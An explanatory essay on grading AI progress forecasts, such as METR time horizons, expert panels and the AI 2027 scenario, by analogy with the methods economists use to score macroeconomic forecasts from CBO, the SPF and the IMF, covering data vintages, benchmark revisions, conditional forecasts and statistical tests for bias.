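# Grading AI Progress Forecasts: What the Scoring of Macroeconomic Forecasts Teaches

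## The two kinds of forecast and their records

A macroeconomic forecast is a prediction about a whole economy, such as how fast output will grow, how many people will be out of work, or how quickly prices will rise. Governments, central banks and private firms have made these forecasts regularly for more than half a century, and in that time economists have worked out standard ways to grade them. A forecast of AI progress is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or of when they will be able to do some task. Most of these forecasts are recent, and the practice of grading them is even more recent.

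The record of macroeconomic forecasts is far larger than the record of AI forecasts. *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019) describes a panel of American forecasters that has answered a questionnaire every quarter since the end of 1968. That makes more than 230 rounds by now, and government statistics settle most of the questions within a year or so. Consensus Economics, a firm that polls economists around the world, says in *The global benchmark for consensus economic forecasts* that it holds 21 million individual forecasts. One of the best-documented records of AI forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which posed 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 with known outcomes. Those 38 cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture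 as well as AI, and the institute's account of how far participants underestimated AI progress rests on four outcomes. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030.

### The economic forecasters

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes an economic forecast each winter to support its budget projections for the US Congress. The forecast in CBO (2026) runs to 2036. CBO (2023) scores the first two years and the first five years of each of the agency's past forecasts, and compares the results with those of the Administration and a private consensus. CBO (2025) adds the Survey of Professional Forecasters to the comparison. Graders have to allow for the legal requirement that CBO assume future fiscal policy will generally follow current law, because its forecast can miss when Congress changes taxes or spending, whatever the quality of its economics. The Administration assumes that the President's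 budget will pass. The private forecasters each make their own assumption about fiscal policy, which their survey does not report.

Staff at the Federal Reserve Board, which heads the US central bank, write a forecast before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. The document is called the Greenbook or, in its later form, the Tealbook. The staff also work from an assumption, in their case about monetary policy. The Fed releases these projections only after five years, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets* cover January 1966 to December 2020. The staff forecast from a few quarters to nine quarters ahead, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *ASCII Data Set from the Board of Governors*. There are eight Greenbook forecasts a year, but the staff also made forecasts between meetings. *Raiders of the lost high-frequency forecasts* uses a newer data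 set of roughly weekly staff forecasts.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the *World Economic Outlook*, which covers most of the world's economies. *Keeping Score*, a chapter of the Fund's own history, traces it to a June 1969 staff paper that only reported the forecasts of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The Fund kept the exercise internal until May 1980. To win unanimous consent for publication, the managing director let members of the executive board delete statements and data about their own countries, so the published version could differ from what the staff had written. That practice faded during the 1980s. In 1984 the staff wrote that readers should view the Fund's medium-term scenarios "not so much as a forecast of what will happen" but as a sign of the policy problems ahead, so scoring them as predictions would test a claim the staff had declined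 to make.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) began in 1968. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research founded it, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990 after the sponsors lost interest. By then, one quarter's survey had gone missing. Croushore and a colleague rebuilt it by asking forecasters for printed copies of the forecasts they had made at the time, which is much safer than relying on their memories. Today the staff send out the questionnaire immediately after the government publishes GDP for the previous quarter, so all panelists start from the same data. They have just over a week to reply. Panelists give both single numbers and probabilities, such as the chance that output will shrink in each of the next four quarters.

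The Philadelphia Fed publishes each economist's answers to its *Survey of Professional Forecasters* under an identification number instead of a name. Croushore and Stark defend this practice by pointing to research suggesting that some forecasters who answer under their own names give extreme forecasts to stand out. Many AI forecasters publish under their own names and presumably face the same temptation.

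The two big private surveys are commercial products. Blue Chip Economic Indicators polls more than 50 analysts at banks, manufacturers, insurers and brokerages, according to Wolters Kluwer's *U.S. Economy Forecast* (2026). The library record for *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* (1976) describes annual forecasts for the current and next year. CBO uses the Blue Chip consensus as its benchmark. Consensus Economics covers up to 100 countries, according to LSEG's *Consensus Economics*. The firm keeps the original, unrevised forecasts from its surveys, so a researcher can look up what economists expected in, say, the summer of 2008.

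| Forecaster | Record begins | How often | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff | January 1966 | Before each policy meeting | A few quarters, at most nine |
| SPF | Fourth quarter of 1968 | Quarterly | Current quarter and the next four; some annual forecasts three years further on; ten-year averages for a few variables |
| IMF | June 1969 internally, May 1980 in print | Twice a year in print since 1984 | Two years, plus medium-term projections |
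| CBO | 1976 | Each winter | Current year plus 5 or 10 more |
| Blue Chip | August 1976 | Monthly | Current and next year |
| Consensus Economics | October 1989 | Monthly | Up to 24 months; 5 to 10 years in an October survey |

### The AI forecasts

AI forecasting has no equivalent of that table. The forecasts come in several formats, most only a few years old, and few follow a fixed calendar.

Some AI progress forecasts come from surveys that ask AI researchers when they expect machines to reach a milestone. The best-known milestones, such as machines outperforming people at every task, are distant, so a grader can check little of what the researchers predicted.

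Expert panels question the same people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, sends monthly questions to AI specialists, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests. It is the AI source most similar in design to the SPF. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round from April and May 2026 in which the panel revisited a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that it had first answered nine months earlier.

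A tournament is usually a single event. The 2022 tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some of its questions are settled in unusual ways. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work. The answer to LEAP's AGI question depends on whether more than half of its panelists agree that such a system exists, under a written definition. Economists also disagree about how to measure unemployment, but a statistical agency publishes a figure every month.

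Dated scenarios describe the coming years in order, with events and sometimes numbers attached to particular months. The most widely read is *AI 2027*, from April 2025. A grader must first extract checkable statements from the narrative and then ask, as with the IMF's scenarios of the 1980s, whether the writers offered the whole scenario as their best guess or as an illustration.

### Benchmark scores and the METR time horizon

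Many numerical AI forecasts predict one of two quantities. The older is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a model's score is normally the percentage it gets right. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). LEAP has asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected the best model to get at least 60% on that benchmark's hard section by 2030. Scores stop at 100%, so a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach that limit. It is also unclear what a rise from 40% to 60% would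 mean outside the test.

To deal with that second problem, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that a model's ability be expressed as a length of human working time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR records how long skilled people take to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps a running list of the results.

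The curve is a logistic one. If *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* ln *t*,

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted separately for each model. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, which gives *t* = e^(*a*/*b*). At *p* = 80% the left side is ln 4, and the answer is smaller by a factor of 4^(1/*b*). With *b* = 1, for instance, a model with a 50% time horizon of four hours has an 80% time horizon of one hour. So a forecast of "the METR time horizon" that leaves out the success rate is impossible to grade. Nor does the figure describe how long the AI works. A five-hour time horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, and it may finish them in minutes.

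The curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Two forecasters who are both off by a factor of two may therefore have misjudged the underlying ability by quite different amounts.

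The METR time horizon lends itself to trend extrapolation, the last of the common kinds of AI forecast, which projects the past rate of growth forward. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours. It had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had recently sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours and Cotra already considered the forecast too low, though the 95% confidence interval on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty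 and colleagues, 2026) reported from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### Four terms and one example

In its spring 2026 round, LEAP asked for the longest 80% METR time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Each median is a *consensus*, a single figure that summarises many people's answers to the same question. (Consensus Economics uses the mean instead.) The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, here roughly eight months, whereas the METR time horizon measures the length of a task. *Resolution* means settling the question from the known outcome, under rules the organisers set beforehand. This question resolves on METR's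 published figures at the end of the year.

The *forecast error* is the forecast minus the outcome, so a negative error is an underestimate. If the outcome were 5 hours, the expert consensus would have an error of 3.4 − 5 = −1.6 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question asks for the longest figure of the year, so unless METR revises this one, the public's forecast of 3 hours will be at least 0.1 hours too low.

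CBO uses the same sign convention. In January 2017 it projected that real GDP would grow by an average of 2.2% a year in 2017 and 2018. Actual growth was 2.6%, so the error was −0.4 percentage points.

### How the comparison reached AI writing

People who think about AI have looked to economists' forecasting records before. In 2014 Vipul Naik published a series of posts about forecasting on LessWrong, a discussion site where advanced AI is a long-standing topic. The posts grew out of work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of such AI, but the institute had not vetted them. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* (Naik, 2014) covers surveys of economists, competitions between statistical methods, Philip Tetlock's study of 28,000 predictions by political experts, and a review of 2,092 technology forecasts.

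*The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting* (Naik, 2014) gives the fuller treatment of economics, covering a dozen papers from 1978 to 2009. Naik concluded that the US consensus was not notably biased, and that its misses usually came from shocks to the economy or poor information at the time. The evidence on individual forecasters was mixed. Keane and Runkle (1990) found individual SPF panelists apparently rational, while Batchelor and Dua (1991) found the Blue Chip consensus unbiased but some of its members biased. One explanation in the literature is that a forecaster may gain more from a distinctive forecast that turns out right than from the most likely one. Papers from the 1970s and early 1980s found more bias than later ones, but they had more limited data, such as polls that researchers ran themselves or the twice-yearly Livingston Survey. Naik offered the list as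 representative, not complete, and it ends long before the pandemic.

Readers objected to the allowance for shocks. One wrote that if people most want to foresee catastrophes, this is like claiming that "you can predict the weather except for typhoons and floods". Another replied that ordinary weather forecasts are useful even if they miss the typhoon. A further reply was that shocks do a disproportionate share of the damage, so when a plan that relies on the forecast fails, it will fail badly. A sceptic also suspected that the test was rigged, because forecasters can never look bad if every large miss counts as a shock. Naik granted that missing shocks was a flaw, but thought it mattered whether a few shocks explained most of the error or whether forecasts went wrong in many small ways.

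Naik's distinction is sound for describing errors, but it doesn't help a reader who needed warning of the shock. That is the typical reader of AI forecasts, since people consult them largely to learn whether capabilities are about to jump. Applying the distinction also requires enough data. With more than 230 quarterly rounds of macroeconomic forecasts, a grader can separate recessions from ordinary quarters and examine the errors in each. But with only four AI outcomes, all dependent on the same underlying progress, a grader can't tell whether forecasters missed one shock or consistently err in the same direction.

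## Deciding what counts as the outcome

To compute a forecast error, a grader has to know the outcome, which is often hard to determine. Official statistics change for years after their first release, and many forecasts describe only what will happen if some assumption holds. Economists have conventions for handling both problems, but AI forecasters, who face them too, have few so far.

### Which GDP figure to use

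The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, before much of the source data has arrived. It publishes two more estimates over the next two months and then revises the figures annually. Roughly every five years it also makes a comprehensive revision that can change definitions as well as data. In 2013, BEA began counting research and development as investment, which raised measured GDP throughout the historical series.

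*A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001) describes how Dean Croushore and Tom Stark reassembled these versions to show the data as an economist would have seen them in the middle of each quarter since late 1965. Economists call each snapshot a *vintage*. The Philadelphia Fed still maintains the collection, so a grader can look up both the data a forecaster had at the time and the figures BEA was reporting at any later date.

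For example, suppose a forecaster had predicted in the spring of 2001 that output would grow at an annual rate of 1% in the second quarter.

| Figure used as the outcome | Growth, annual rate | Error of a 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, July 2001 | 0.7% | +0.3 points |
| Annual revision, July 2002 | −1.6% | +2.6 points |
| Recent vintages | about 2.5% | about −1.5 points |

The forecast was nearly right when judged against the first published figure. It looked far too optimistic a year later, when the figures showed that the economy had contracted. More recent data show that the economy grew in that quarter, which makes the forecast too pessimistic.

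The case for using an early figure is that forecasters are predicting GDP as BEA defines it at the time, and they shouldn't lose marks for failing to foresee a change of definition. But people consult forecasts to learn about the economy, and later figures describe it better. Many evaluators compromise on the third estimate, or on the last vintage before a comprehensive revision. I think either is defensible as long as the grader chooses before looking at the errors, because a grader who chooses afterwards can usually find a vintage that makes the forecaster look good.

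### Forecasts that rest on an assumption

A conditional forecast, such as CBO's, which assumes that current law won't change, can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged the economy or because the assumption failed. Many central banks assume that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect, and some used to assume that rates would not change at all. These forecasts can turn out wrong because the bank acts on them. If a central bank forecasts inflation above its target, it will probably raise rates above the assumed path, and the rise will pull inflation below the forecast.

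One way to adjust is to estimate the effect of the broken assumption and remove it. CBO's January 2017 growth forecast, for instance, had an error of −0.4 points for 2017 and 2018. Congress then cut taxes in December 2017, and in April 2018 CBO estimated that the cut would make GDP about 0.3% larger in 2018. That is about 0.15 points a year over two years, so CBO's error after adjusting for the tax cut was closer to −0.25. Congress also raised spending in early 2018, which would explain some of the remaining error. But the estimate usually comes from the forecaster's own model, and the forecaster has an interest in blaming the assumption.

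Evaluators have other methods that rely less on the forecaster. They can focus on short forecast horizons, since a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have most of its effect on output and inflation. They can compare forecasters who made different assumptions, such as CBO and the Administration. They can also adjust the usual test for predictable errors to allow for a forecast's assumed interest-rate path, as Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright proposed in 2008.

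### When the test itself changes

AI benchmarks have vintages too. In January 2026 METR revised the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 73 new tasks, 15 removed and 53 altered, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but that accounted for a relatively small share of the change in results.

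METR gave both old and new estimates for seven models:

| Model | 50% METR time horizon, version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

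Suppose someone predicted in spring 2025 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that August would be three hours. GPT-5 held the record then, and its estimated time horizon was 42 minutes below the forecast on version 1.0 and 34 minutes above it on version 1.1. Both estimates' confidence intervals include three hours, so a careful grader would not call the forecast a miss on either version.

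Time horizon estimates fell for the old models and rose for the recent ones, so the measured trend became steeper. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days on version 1.0 and every 131 days on version 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend, but it still considers the new set an improvement.

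Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether a simple conversion could connect the two versions. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the old and new results for seven systems:

log₂(new) = *α* + *β* log₂(old).

Costa estimated *β* at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If *β* were 1, the new version would multiply every model's time horizon by the same factor, and a grader could convert an old forecast by applying that factor. At 1.206, a model whose time horizon is twice another's on the old version has a time horizon about 2.3 times the other's on the new version. Because the ratios between time horizons change, forecasts of the growth rate need converting as much as forecasts of the level.

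Seven systems can't support much more than that. The interval barely excludes 1, and leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculated that a grader would need about 31 systems measured on both versions to reliably detect a 10% departure from 1. The two versions also don't provide independent tests of a forecast, because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

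METR makes the grader's job easier by keeping both versions on its results page and linking to the raw data, a small equivalent of Croushore and Stark's collection. But it calculated version 1.0 only for models released up to November 2025, so anyone who forecast a 2026 result with version 1.0 in mind will have to accept some kind of conversion.

A version number isn't always enough to identify the outcome, either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), from March, reports that fixing a mistake in METR's statistical model cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. METR made the fix after releasing version 1.1, and Costa was still using the name "1.1" in August. In November METR changed the tasks again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology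 Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. LEAP's panelists had forecast the year's longest 80% time horizon that spring, before the change, so whoever settles that question will have to decide whether results on the new tasks count.

The choice of analysis also matters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This suggests that forecasts of the doubling time can be graded more reliably than forecasts of the time horizon, at least while the tasks stay the same. When METR changed the tasks, its estimate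 of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth.

New versions also change the forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) listed the switch to version 1.1 first among their reasons for expecting automated coding sooner. Their forecasts from before and after January 2026 therefore rest on different data about the same models.

### How thin the record is

Costa's audit went beyond the two METR versions to cover 62 AI systems released up to August 12, 2026. Of these, 27 were closed (their developers keep the model private) and 35 were open-weight (anyone can download the model). Costa wanted to know whether public data could support forecasts of capability based on *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to build a model.

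Training compute was available for 43 systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven systems had both. None of the open-weight systems had a METR time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed ones had no compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. The gaps follow from what companies choose to disclose, so a forecaster can't treat them as random. A forecaster who fits a line through those seven systems is extrapolating from older systems that may be unlike the ones the forecast is about.

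The results also come largely from one source. The audit had 71 substantive quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, and 52 of them came from METR's time horizon programme. Costa calculated that, because the sources contributed so unevenly, the record was equivalent to one with fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's method is biased, most of the evidence shares that bias, and there are few results from other sources to reveal it. Costa chose the 62 systems by hand, so these proportions may not hold for AI evaluation in general.

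Costa also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, on six systems. The slope was 1.31 on raw percentage scores. On the logit scale, which is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, it was 0.98, close to the slope of 1 that a simple shift would give. Whether the new test stretched the scale depends on how the grader expresses the scores, and six systems are far too few to settle which result is correct.

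### Three questions that were hard to settle

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI developments through the end of 2025, and Epoch AI published an analysis of the results. The forecasters came close on most of the benchmarks, but three questions show how much a forecast's grade can depend on what counts as the outcome.

The first question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in persuasion, meaning their power to change people's minds, from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework, and the organisers left the question unresolved. That is reasonable, but it affects the score. OpenAI did raise its rating in the other three risk areas, where the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. Without the persuasion question, the median forecasts average 52%, and all three events happened. If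 the organisers had resolved it as "no", the average would have been 49% and three of the four events would have happened, so the forecasters would have looked less underconfident.

The second concerned OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. The median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first reported an outcome of 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The revision doubled the error, from −6.3 points to −12.6. A major update in July had also altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them use live data from the web, so the forecasts and the final result may refer to noticeably different tests.

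The third question asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting figure, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. If forecasters had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion, and the error would have been about −$8.6 billion instead of −$14.4 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains about 40% of the error. The Survey of Professional Forecasters avoids this problem through the timing of its questionnaire.

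Even when a question has a clear answer, the starting score and the outcome can come from different tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's, which often give lower scores. Epoch AI's highest result for the model behind that starting score was about 18.7%.

The grades can have vintages too. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which they helped write. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was 75%.

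### Dates that assume full speed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also publishes forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. Until August 2026, it was unclear whether those dates allowed for delays such as government intervention. The group's supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters were assuming no such delays. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that the group's dates would from then on assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. They thought this more informative than guessing how much governments or companies might slow things down.

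Forecasting AI milestones on the assumption that governments won't slow progress has some appeal, but it makes the dates harder to grade. If a milestone arrives before the forecast date, the forecast was too slow regardless of what governments did, because a slowdown can only delay a milestone. If the date passes without the milestone, the grader has to work out whether a slowdown occurred and how long a delay it caused. Over many forecasts, it would be easier to show that forecasters were too cautious than that they were too bold.

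The condition is also vague. CBO's assumption refers to written law, so anyone can check later whether Congress changed it. It is much less clear whether AI is moving "as fast as is technically feasible" when, for example, a company holds back a model for a month of safety testing. The group's wording has varied, too. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A one-month delay would break the August condition but probably not the November one.

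In the same post they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies took that advice, nobody could check the forecast directly. A central bank has the same problem when its inflation forecast leads it to raise rates, and the same remedy is available here. The group's August model can simulate policies that reduce the compute available for AI development, so after a slowdown a grader could rerun it with the compute that companies actually used and compare the new date with what happened. The grader would still be relying on the forecasters' own model, which is also the weakness of CBO's adjustment. Forecasts of intermediate quantities, such as METR time horizons, would be easier to check.

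### Questions that official statistics can settle

Some forecasts about AI can use the same outcomes as ordinary economic forecasts. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked how fast the US economy would grow over the five years to the beginning of 2030, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

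The median economist in the survey expected growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. Eight of nine other forecasts the researchers collected, from bodies such as the IMF and CBO, were between 1.9% and 2.1%. So in 2030 a grader can check whether the economists were right to expect more growth than most official and private forecasters did.

The question specifies BEA data but not which vintage. The vintage matters less here than it does for a single quarter, because even a revision as large as the 4-point swing for the second quarter of 2001 would change a five-year average by only about 0.2 points. The dates are a bigger problem. The survey's formula divides real GDP "in 2030" by real GDP "in 2025", but the results describe the forecasts as covering 2025 to 2029. With annual figures, the formula would leave out growth in 2025 and include growth in 2030. If there is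 a recession in either year, the choice of period could determine whose forecast was closer.

The forecasts for the three AI scenarios are harder to check. A panel of experts would decide which scenario best matched reality, and only the forecast for that scenario would be scored. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, so their 3.3% growth forecast for it will probably never be tested. GDP growth alone can't show which scenario occurred, because the economists' typical range under rapid progress ran from 1.2% to 5.5%, which includes the 2.5% they expected overall.

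The survey's short-term questions are easier to grade. They ask for the US unemployment and inflation rates in March 2026, which statisticians revise very little. Other questions came with a fallback. One asks what share of American working hours will involve generative AI, according to a future version of a St. Louis Fed study. If nobody repeats the study, a panel will choose a substitute.

Costa lists what a serious forecast should specify, including the benchmark version, the exact test conditions and a scoring plan fixed in advance. Taken together with the cases above, that suggests several things to write down before anyone makes a forecast:

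1. The source and version of the outcome, and the date on which the grader will read it. "METR's 80% time horizon" is too vague after a year with three changes.
2. What happens if the publisher changes the test. The organisers could use the last result from the old version, or convert the new result with a published formula, but they need enough systems measured on both versions to fit one.
3. Who runs the test and under what conditions. The starting figure and the outcome should come from the same evaluator.
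4. The date of every starting figure that forecasters see.
5. What happens if a category or data series disappears, and in particular whether the question is void or resolves as "no".
6. For a conditional forecast, what would break the condition, who decides whether it broke, and whether the forecast then drops out of the record or gets an adjusted score.

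## Measuring errors and testing for bias

Once a grader has settled on an outcome, scoring one forecast takes a single subtraction. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts and a way to average the errors. Economists mostly use three averages. For *n* errors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ they are:

- mean error = (1/*n*) Σ *e*ᵢ
- mean absolute error = (1/*n*) Σ |*e*ᵢ|
- root mean square error (RMSE) = √[(1/*n*) Σ *e*ᵢ²]

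In January 2000, CBO forecast that real GDP would grow by 3.3% that year and 3.1% in 2001. GDP actually grew by 4.1% and 1.0%, so the errors (forecast minus actual) were −0.8 and +2.1 points. The mean error is +0.65 points because the two misses partly cancel. The mean absolute error is 1.45 points, and the RMSE is 1.6 because squaring gives the larger miss more weight. CBO averages growth over the two years before calculating the error, which gives a single error of +0.7 points for the whole forecast.

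The square of the RMSE equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors around their mean, so a grader can work out how much of a forecaster's squared error comes from forecasting too high or too low on average. CBO's five-year forecasts of the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills had a mean error of +1.2 points and an RMSE of 1.6. The squares are 1.44 and 2.56, so more than half of the squared error came from forecasting too high on average.

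### Two tests

Even an unbiased forecaster will rarely have a mean error of exactly zero. A grader has to ask whether the mean is further from zero than chance would explain. The simplest test is a regression of the errors on a constant, which economists associate with a 1990 paper by Ken Holden and David Peel:

*e*ₜ = *α* + *u*ₜ

Here *α* is the bias and *u*ₜ is the part of each error that the bias doesn't explain. The test takes four steps:

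1. Calculate the mean error, which is the estimate of *α*.
2. Calculate the standard deviation *s* of the errors.
3. Divide *s* by √*n* to get the standard error, which is how much the mean would typically vary by chance.
4. Divide the mean error by the standard error to get *t*. At the usual 5% level, the grader concludes that there is bias if *t* is beyond about ±2 with 40 forecasts, or beyond ±3.18 with only four.

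Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, set out an older test that regresses the outcome *A* on the forecast *F*:

*A*ₜ = *a* + *bF*ₜ + *u*ₜ

For a good forecaster, the intercept *a* should be 0 and the slope *b* should be 1. This regression can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the mean error. Suppose a forecaster predicts 0% growth in bad years and 4% in good years, and growth turns out to be 1% and 3%. The errors average to zero, but the regression gives an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.5 because the forecaster exaggerates every swing. The grader tests the two values together, since a fitted line that is slightly too steep will also have an intercept that is too low.

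The example also illustrates Holden and Peel's objection to using the older Mincer-Zarnowitz regression as a test of bias. A forecaster with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 is unbiased, but a forecaster can be unbiased with other values. In a background document on multilateral surveillance, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office uses the regression on a constant to test for bias and the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression to test for efficiency.

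Both tests assume that the errors are independent, which is false when forecast periods overlap. CBO makes a five-year forecast every winter, so its forecasts from 2010 and 2011 have four years in common, and a surprise in 2012 affects both. If the surprises in different years are independent, the errors of five-year forecasts made one year apart have a correlation of 0.8, those made two years apart 0.6, and so on down to 0.2. The variance of the mean error is then 1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 5 times as large as the simple formula gives, and the standard error is about 2.2 times as large. For two-year forecasts, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large. In practice, graders estimate the correlations from the errors themselves, often with a method that Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published in 1987.

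### What the tests find in economics

CBO's 2023 record covers forecasts made from around 1980 onwards. These are the mean errors, in percentage points:

| | CBO, two years | Administration, two years | Blue Chip, two years | CBO, five years | Administration, five years | Blue Chip, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output growth | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
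| Consumer price inflation | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Three-month interest rate | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Ten-year interest rate | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

CBO and the private forecasters have almost no bias on growth, unemployment or inflation. The Administration is more optimistic about growth, which is unsurprising because it assumes its own budget will pass. Its 40 five-year growth forecasts have a mean error of +0.5 and an RMSE of 1.2. The simple formula gives a *t* of about 2.9, which looks like clear bias, but multiplying the standard error by 2.2 to correct for overlap lowers *t* to about 1.3.

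The interest-rate errors are harder to dismiss. CBO's five-year forecasts of the three-month rate still have a *t* of about 3 after the same correction. That *t* is probably too high, because unexpected changes in interest rates tend to persist for years, which makes the errors more correlated than the overlap alone would.

CBO attributes the interest-rate errors mainly to a decline in rates that began in the early 1980s and lasted much longer than forecasters expected. The SPF's panel of professional forecasters made the same mistake. Cochrane's *Interest-rate surveys* includes a chart by Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, showing that the panel repeatedly predicted rising ten-year rates over two decades while rates mostly fell. Cochrane adds that the Fed's forecasts follow a similar pattern, and that the panel's forecasts are right whenever rates happen to rise.

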